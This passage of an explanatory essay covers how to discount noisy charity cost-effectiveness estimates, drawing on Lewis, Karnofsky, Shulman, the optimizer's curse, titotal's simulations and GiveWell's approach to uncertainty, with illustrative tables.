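The last term grows as r² falls, so wide uncertainty offsets part of the discount. The table below shows this for the $45 nets, using the DCP2's median and a σ of 1.75. None of these figures comes from Lewis.

| r² | Cost per DALY at the median | Cost per DALY at the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $52 | $45 |
| 0.8 | $61 | $45 |
| 0.4 | $110 | $44 |

Here uncertainty offsets the whole discount. The formula moves the estimate towards the mean of all interventions, not the median, and the estimate for the nets was already close to the mean. At $45 per DALY, the nets avert 22 DALYs per $1,000, and the mean in the DCP2 is 23 DALYs per $1,000.

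Estimates well above the mean still fall when discounted. With an r² of 0.5, discounting would have raised the DCP2's faulty figure for deworming from $3.41 per DALY to $26 at the median and $12 at the expected value. Both are large corrections, but they are still below GiveWell's best guess of $30 to $80 after it found the errors.

### Bias

Correlation only measures whether estimates and true values rise and fall together. A commenter on Lewis's post imagined someone who expects to save 100, 200 and 300 lives in three successive years and actually saves 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect, so the method makes no correction, yet every estimate is a hundred times too high. The commenter thought GiveWell's estimates might have a similar problem, because they had been falling by a factor of ten every couple of years.

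Lewis assumed that errors were roughly symmetrical, arguing that people who expected their estimates to be wrong in a particular direction would already have revised them. That is reasonable as long as people check their record. If closer study has usually cut an evaluator's estimates to a third, the evaluator should cut the next one to a third as well, before any discount for noise.

### Karnofsky's argument

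Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had argued for such discounts three years before Lewis, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticized people who rank charities by rough calculations without asking how reliable each calculation is. One of his examples was a 2010 argument by Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that recommended charities. Crouch argued that even if the 26% of a deworming charity's budget spent on other things achieved nothing, the charity would still do very well, because its cost would rise only from $3.40 per DALY, the DCP2's faulty figure, to $4.60.

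Karnofsky compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. To account for this, BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking site, added ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

For charities, he started from a prior, meaning what one believes about an action's value before seeing the estimate. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 (an average action) and a standard deviation of 1, and that an estimate of X has an error with standard deviation s. Weighting the prior and the estimate by the inverse of their variances gives a final value of X/(1 + s²). This is the same as multiplying X by r² when estimates contain independent noise.

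Karnofsky then considered estimates so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, and set s equal to X. The final value becomes X/(1 + X²), which peaks at 0.5 when X is 1, then falls to 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.001 when X is 1,000. He used this to answer "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless given $10. Anyone who multiplies probability by harm must pay if the number is large enough. In Karnofsky's model, a larger threat deserves less attention, because the possible error grows with the size of the threat.

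Karnofsky developed the model in November 2011, in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. If K independent estimates all give X with the same large error, the final value is X/(1 + X²/K), which peaks at half the square root of K. One estimate can raise it to at most 0.5, four to 1, and 100 to 5. Karnofsky argued that when information is poor, it is better to check a charity from many angles than to look for one with a more impressive estimate.

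Lewis found it deeply implausible that raising an estimate from 10 to 20 should make a charity look worse. He blamed the assumption that the error always equals the estimate. Under that assumption, any estimate taken alone leaves about a one-in-six chance that the charity is worse than average, and the possible harm grows with the promised benefit. Lewis preferred to treat errors as multiplicative. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, an estimate of 1,000 has a much larger absolute error than an estimate of 10, but it still implies a higher expected value.

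Toby Ord also doubted that errors grow so fast, and suggested an error of X/2 or the square root of X instead. With X/2, the curve has the same shape but its peak is twice as high. With the square root, the final value is X/(1 + X), which rises with X but stays below 1.

Karnofsky didn't find the falling curve strange. He told another critic that if his own calculation for nets had come out at $0.0001 per life saved, he would have suspected a mistake. *How much do you believe your results* partly supports him. Suppose half of the imaginary trials have a noise of 1 and half have a noise of 3, but nobody knows which are which. A result of 2.5 then implies an expected quality of 0.64, while a result of 4.5 implies only 0.52, because a result that high almost certainly came from a noisy trial. A higher estimate can therefore imply a lower expected quality if it is a sign of a larger error. Karnofsky's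 model assumes that a higher estimate is always a sign of a larger error.

### Successes that have already happened

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on GiveWell's second post, objected to the bell-shaped prior. Vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending on saving lives in rich countries. Under a bell curve, a charity a hundred times as good as one at the 90th percentile is so improbable that fraud or error would be a better explanation, whatever the evidence. Someone with that prior could not believe, even in hindsight, in the success of smallpox vaccination or of the crop research behind the Green Revolution.

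Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally use a bell curve for lives saved, and said he had chosen it for simplicity. He thought a log-normal prior was quite defensible, but Shulman considered that too thin-tailed also. Astronomers had found 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause a mass extinction, for a few million dollars a year over two decades. If humanity has a long and populous future, preventing its extinction would do an immense amount of good per dollar. A prior that rules out such cost-effectiveness therefore implies that humanity almost certainly has no such future, and Shulman didn't think anybody could learn that from their views about charity.

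The following chances are illustrations, with the log-normal σ at 1.75 and the Pareto α at 1.11, the value Dickens fitted to the DCP3.

| Prior | At least 100 times the 90th percentile | At least a million times the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, centred on zero | below 1 in 10^3,000 | lower still |
| Log-normal | 1 in 22,000 | below 1 in 10^19 |
| Pareto | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 46 million |

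Shulman's objection rules out the normal prior. The log-normal can allow for vaccines but not anything like the asteroid case. Karnofsky replied that his broad conclusions should hold even for most power laws, as long as the chance of an impact above X falls faster than X rises, but he hadn't proved it.

The discount also depends on the shape of the prior. Suppose errors are multiplicative, with a σ of 1. With the log-normal prior, r² is 0.75 and the proportion lost grows with the estimate: an estimate of ten times the mean falls to 5.7 times, while an estimate of a million times the mean falls to about 33,000 times. With the Pareto prior, every estimate far out in the tail shrinks to the same fraction of its original size, e^(−(α − ½)), or 54%, where α is the Pareto exponent. An estimate of a million times the mean therefore falls to about 540,000 times.

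Under both priors, a very high estimate should come down, and by more when it is less reliable. Lewis was right about that, but his figures, such as $97 for nets or 25 animals per $1,000, depended on the units he chose. Better data on ordinary health programmes would help to discount estimates for other ordinary programmes. It would help much less with an estimate a million times the mean, where the two priors differ sixteenfold and there are hardly any past cases to compare.

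## When looking for the best option still pays

Donors who discount an estimate are usually also comparing it with others, and choosing the highest adds another bias. James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in *The optimizer's curse* (2006) that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased.

An estimate is unbiased if repeating the study many times would give the right answer on average. But even when every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value was overestimated. Suppose three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 30 options, the highest averages about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser (2011) quoted in *The Optimizer's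 Curse and How to Beat It*.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation of error apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, and it is the best one 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the shortfall is only 0.07. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in their simulation. Their correction the next year said that the shortfall was larger than they had reported and shrank more slowly as the true values got further apart.

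### Thirty charities

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 February 2026, the blogger titotal applied the idea to charity evaluation by simulating an evaluator who ranks 30 charities by lives saved per million dollars. The true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the errors follow one with a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the winner's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or roughly 25% above the true figure. The evaluator still found the best charity slightly more than half the time.

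Then titotal made half of the charities "speculative". Their estimates had errors four times as large, but their true effects were drawn from the same distribution. A speculative charity now ranked first in 93% of runs, and it was usually the wrong choice. Donors who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as those who followed the ranking. The best speculative charities were as good as the best of the others, but the evaluator was much worse at finding them.

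Smith and Winkler's remedy is to take a weighted average of the estimate and a prior guess. The weight on the estimate is

1 / (1 + (error spread ÷ true spread)²),

which is the r² of the previous section for estimates with independent noise. It comes to 0.8 for the better-studied charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With a prior guess of 0, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a better-studied charity and 50 for a speculative one, so a speculative charity needs four times the estimate to draw level. After this correction, the evaluator chose a better-studied charity in 90% of runs, picked the right type about 75% of the time, and saved more lives than under any of the other strategies titotal tried.

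If all the errors had the same spread, every estimate would shrink by the same proportion and the ranking would stay the same. The donor would choose the same charity but expect less from it. The shrinkage still matters to a funder who only supports programmes above some minimum, because a few programmes' estimates will exceed that minimum by luck.

The weight also depends on how much the charities really differ. If the true effects of the speculative charities were four times as spread out as those of the others, both types would get a weight of 0.8, and the donor would usually do best by choosing a speculative one.

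### Heavy tails and heavy errors

Effective altruists often reply that real charities differ far more than those in the simulations. One commenter on *How much do you believe your results* argued that if the best programme is ten standard deviations above the mean, normally distributed noise will hardly affect its estimate. The commenter added that the noise in a trial should be roughly normal because a trial averages the results of many people. In a follow-up, titotal gave the true effects very fat tails, and the overestimate almost disappeared.

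The reply works if the errors are additive and thin-tailed. Suppose the true values of 100 programmes are log-normal with a σ of 1.75. The best programme will typically be about 81 times as good as the median, and the second best about 43 times. If the estimates are off by around 10 times the median value in either direction, they will rarely rank the second best above the best.

But a trial usually measures only one input of a cost-effectiveness estimate. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) describes models that multiply together the size of a problem, the cost of a programme and its effect. Errors in the inputs therefore multiply too, as Lewis assumed, and grow with the differences between programmes. If a one-standard-deviation error multiplies or divides an estimate by three, the estimate for the second-best programme in the example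 exceeds the estimate for the best about one time in three.

Fat-tailed errors can be worse still. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa studied what happens when one selects ever higher estimates, each the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the errors have thin tails, like those of a bell curve, the expected true value keeps rising without limit. If the errors have a fat tail and the true values a sufficiently thinner one, the expected true value eventually falls back to the average and the selection achieves nothing, because a huge estimate is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge true value. If both have the same fat tail, each of the highest estimates is equally likely to be almost all true value or almost all error.

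A companion post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), gives the proof. The proof requires the error's tail to be fatter by more than a linear factor, so a slightly fatter tail may not be enough. It also requires the errors to be independent of the true values, which one reader found implausible for most uses. In charity evaluation, the programmes that are hardest to measure may also vary most in value.

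The same mathematics applies to errors that multiply the true value, if we take logarithms first. When the logarithms of both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, a higher estimate implies a higher expected value, however noisy the estimate is. Occasional blunders, like the hundredfold errors in the DCP2's deworming figures, break this rule.

Suppose 99 of the 100 estimates in the example are perfect and one, chosen at random, is a hundred times too high. The faulty estimate will rank first about 55% of the time. When it does, that programme will typically be about three times as good as the median, while the best one is 81 times as good as the median. But an error has to push a programme near the top to mislead a donor, so checking the few highest estimates would catch most of the errors that matter.

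### How much a search is worth

A donor can be badly wrong about how good the winner is and still be right to choose it. To see how much the choice gains, take 100 options with log-normal true values (σ = 1.75) and independent log-normal errors. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51, so the logarithm of the top estimate is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. A fraction r of that carries over to the true value, which is therefore typically

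e^(r × 1.75 × 2.51)

times the median. The table repeats the calculation for 10 and 1,000 options. All of these figures are illustrations, not measurements of real charities.

| r² of the estimates | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 64 | 217 |
| 0.4 | 5.5 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 4 | 6 |

These are typical values, which leave out rare exceptional results, so the fair comparison is with the median option and not the mean.

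With an r² of 0.4 and 100 options, the top estimate is around 1,000 times the median, while the option it describes is typically worth 16 times the median. The estimate is more than 60 times too high, but the option is still far better than an ordinary one. With an r² of 0.1, the top estimate is about a million times the median, and the option is typically worth only four times the median.

Better estimates help at least as much as a wider search here. With 100 options and an r² of 0.4, the typical result is 16. Increasing the number of options tenfold raises it to 36, while increasing r² to 0.9 instead raises it to 64. Ten options studied well are nearly as good as 100 studied moderately. If the best option could absorb all the money, a funder could spend up to three-quarters of its budget on raising r² from 0.4 to 0.9 and still get a better result overall.

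In the follow-up, titotal did a similar calculation for a funder with $100 million and 30 charities whose true effects follow a bell curve. Research that reduced the error spread from 200 lives to 50 raised the true effect of the chosen charity from 85 lives per million dollars to 181, so it would be worth paying for at any price below $53 million. No real funder knows these numbers so exactly, and titotal didn't recommend spending half an endowment on research.

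Splitting the money among several of the top charities is an easier precaution. In titotal's runs it reduced the overestimate, but usually also the number of lives saved, because the second and third choices were worse on average than the first. It helped when one charity was ten times as uncertain as the rest without the donor knowing, since a donor who gave everything to the top charity would often have chosen that one.

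### GiveWell and its critics

Muehlhauser called Smith and Winkler's remedy "rather straightforward". Chris Smith (2019), who had been mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. The remedy requires a prior and a measure of how accurate the estimates are. A company that has recorded its forecasts and results over many years can work these out, but a philanthropist usually can't, because few programmes have had their real impact measured carefully.

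Chris Smith thought it a mistake to treat the guesses that fill this gap like the odds of a coin toss, and called them "hazy probabilities". For example, he put the chance that someone develops whole-brain emulation (a working computer copy of a brain) in his lifetime at 1 in 10,000, then thought 1 in 100 might be better, and settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He also objected to Karnofsky's suggestion that people adjust estimates by intuition and call the result Bayesian. He thought people who can describe a prior can do the calculation, and otherwise they are just using ordinary judgement.

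The simulation with 30 charities shows how much a wrong guess can matter. If the evaluator thought the speculative charities' estimates had an error spread of 100 instead of 200, the weight on those estimates would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. By a rough calculation, a speculative charity would still come top about two-thirds of the time, which is an improvement on 93% but far above the 10% under the right weight.

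Statisticians can partly solve this problem by estimating the prior from the whole set of estimates. In that simulation, the better-studied charities' estimates have a standard deviation of about 112. If the evaluator knows that the errors have a standard deviation of 50, the standard deviation of the true values must be √(112² − 50²), or about 100. Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, noted that Smith and Winkler's paper and one he co-wrote a year later both used hierarchical models, which work on this principle. But the evaluator still has to know the size of the errors, and Chris Smith thought philanthropists lacked that knowledge.

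He offered no formula of his own, but preferred options that look good under several different models and programmes whose results people can observe and learn from. In the comments he said that treating children for worms in places where nearly all infections are light was almost certainly not among the best health programmes, and that a survey of experts would probably have favoured something else. Another commenter pointed out that an option can also look good under many models by luck. But if the models make different mistakes, that takes more luck than looking good under one model.

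Noah Haber, who shared first prize in GiveWell's 2022 contest for critiques of its work, proposed that GiveWell calculate its uncertainty by giving every input a range of possible values and running thousands of simulations with inputs drawn at random from those ranges. GiveWell would then rank programmes by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th, instead of its best guess. Another entry, *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* (Tanae Rao, 2022), suggested using the measured uncertainty to make explicit Bayesian adjustments to the final estimates.

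When it announced the winners, GiveWell thought Haber's entry might change how it accounted for uncertainty overall. A year later, in December 2023, it decided to keep ranking programmes by its best guesses, arguing that it had already made most of the necessary discounts to the inputs.

The largest discount GiveWell described was for deworming. Follow-ups to a single trial found that treating children for worms raised their annual incomes as adults by about 10%. Nobody had replicated the result, and it looked implausibly large next to the programme's modest effects on outcomes such as schooling. GiveWell therefore multiplied the effect by 0.13, which reduced it to 1.3%. For seasonal malaria medicine, where several good trials broadly agreed, GiveWell used the measured effect almost unchanged.

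GiveWell's simplified model of a mosquito-net programme in Uganda had a best guess that the programme did 18 times as much good as giving the money to poor households in cash. The 25th and 75th percentiles were 7 and 27 times. If the distribution is roughly log-normal, its 20th percentile is about 6 times cash. Haber's rule would then rank the nets below a programme with a best guess of only 10 times cash but a 20th percentile of 7.

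If the inputs already include the right discounts, that change would be a mistake. An estimate that equals the expected value given all the evidence needs no further correction, even if it is the highest of a hundred. Using a low percentile would therefore discount the nets a second time. GiveWell said that if it ever removed its discounts from the inputs, it would rather move the final estimates towards a prior for each programme than use a fixed percentile. It preferred to adjust inputs because it found it easier to judge whether an effect on income was plausible than whether a final figure was.

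This argument is sound as long as the discounts are about right, but small mistakes compound. If five multiplied inputs are each 20% too favourable, the final estimate is about 2.5 times what it should be. titotal suspected that GiveWell was still judging each programme in isolation, which could leave a much more uncertain programme with an unfair advantage after the same scrutiny.

GiveWell found cases where it hadn't been sceptical enough. It estimated how much mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide weakens bed nets from averages of very noisy laboratory tests. It cut the effect of nets by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, which would make nets in Nigeria look twice as good if everything else were equal. GiveWell thought the difference was mostly noise and that it might be sending too little money to Chad. In another model, it had assumed that rotavirus caused 2% of young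 children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi. Yet a trial in India had found that the rotavirus vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%.

GiveWell also admitted it couldn't tell whether its discounts brought the estimates closer to the truth, because it rarely observes the true values. The 0.13 for deworming could be too high or too low. GiveWell hoped to learn more by looking back at past grants, and gave weight to expert opinion and charities' track records as well as its models. It noted that good forecasters in politics and finance also combine several perspectives. A commenter on titotal's post objected that those forecasters combine predictions, which is different from combining decisions. If a donor averages several predictions and then maximizes expected value, an enormous estimate from one model can still determine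 the choice.

GiveWell has been slow to publish ranges for its estimates. In 2023 it planned to add 25th and 75th percentiles to its final estimates for top charities. Some time after June 2024, its researcher Alex Cohen wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that GiveWell had published only checks that vary one input at a time. He said it would add the ranges but still didn't intend to base its decisions on them. In February 2026, titotal wrote that GiveWell still made no explicit correction for the optimiser's curse.

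GiveWell does protect donors without such a correction when it limits its top charities fund to programmes with a large body of evidence from randomized trials, which titotal thought avoided most of the problem. Donors to that fund have fewer options, but the estimates have a higher r². In the illustrative table, ten options with an r² of 0.9 are better than 1,000 with an r² of 0.1, but worse than 1,000 with an r² of 0.4.
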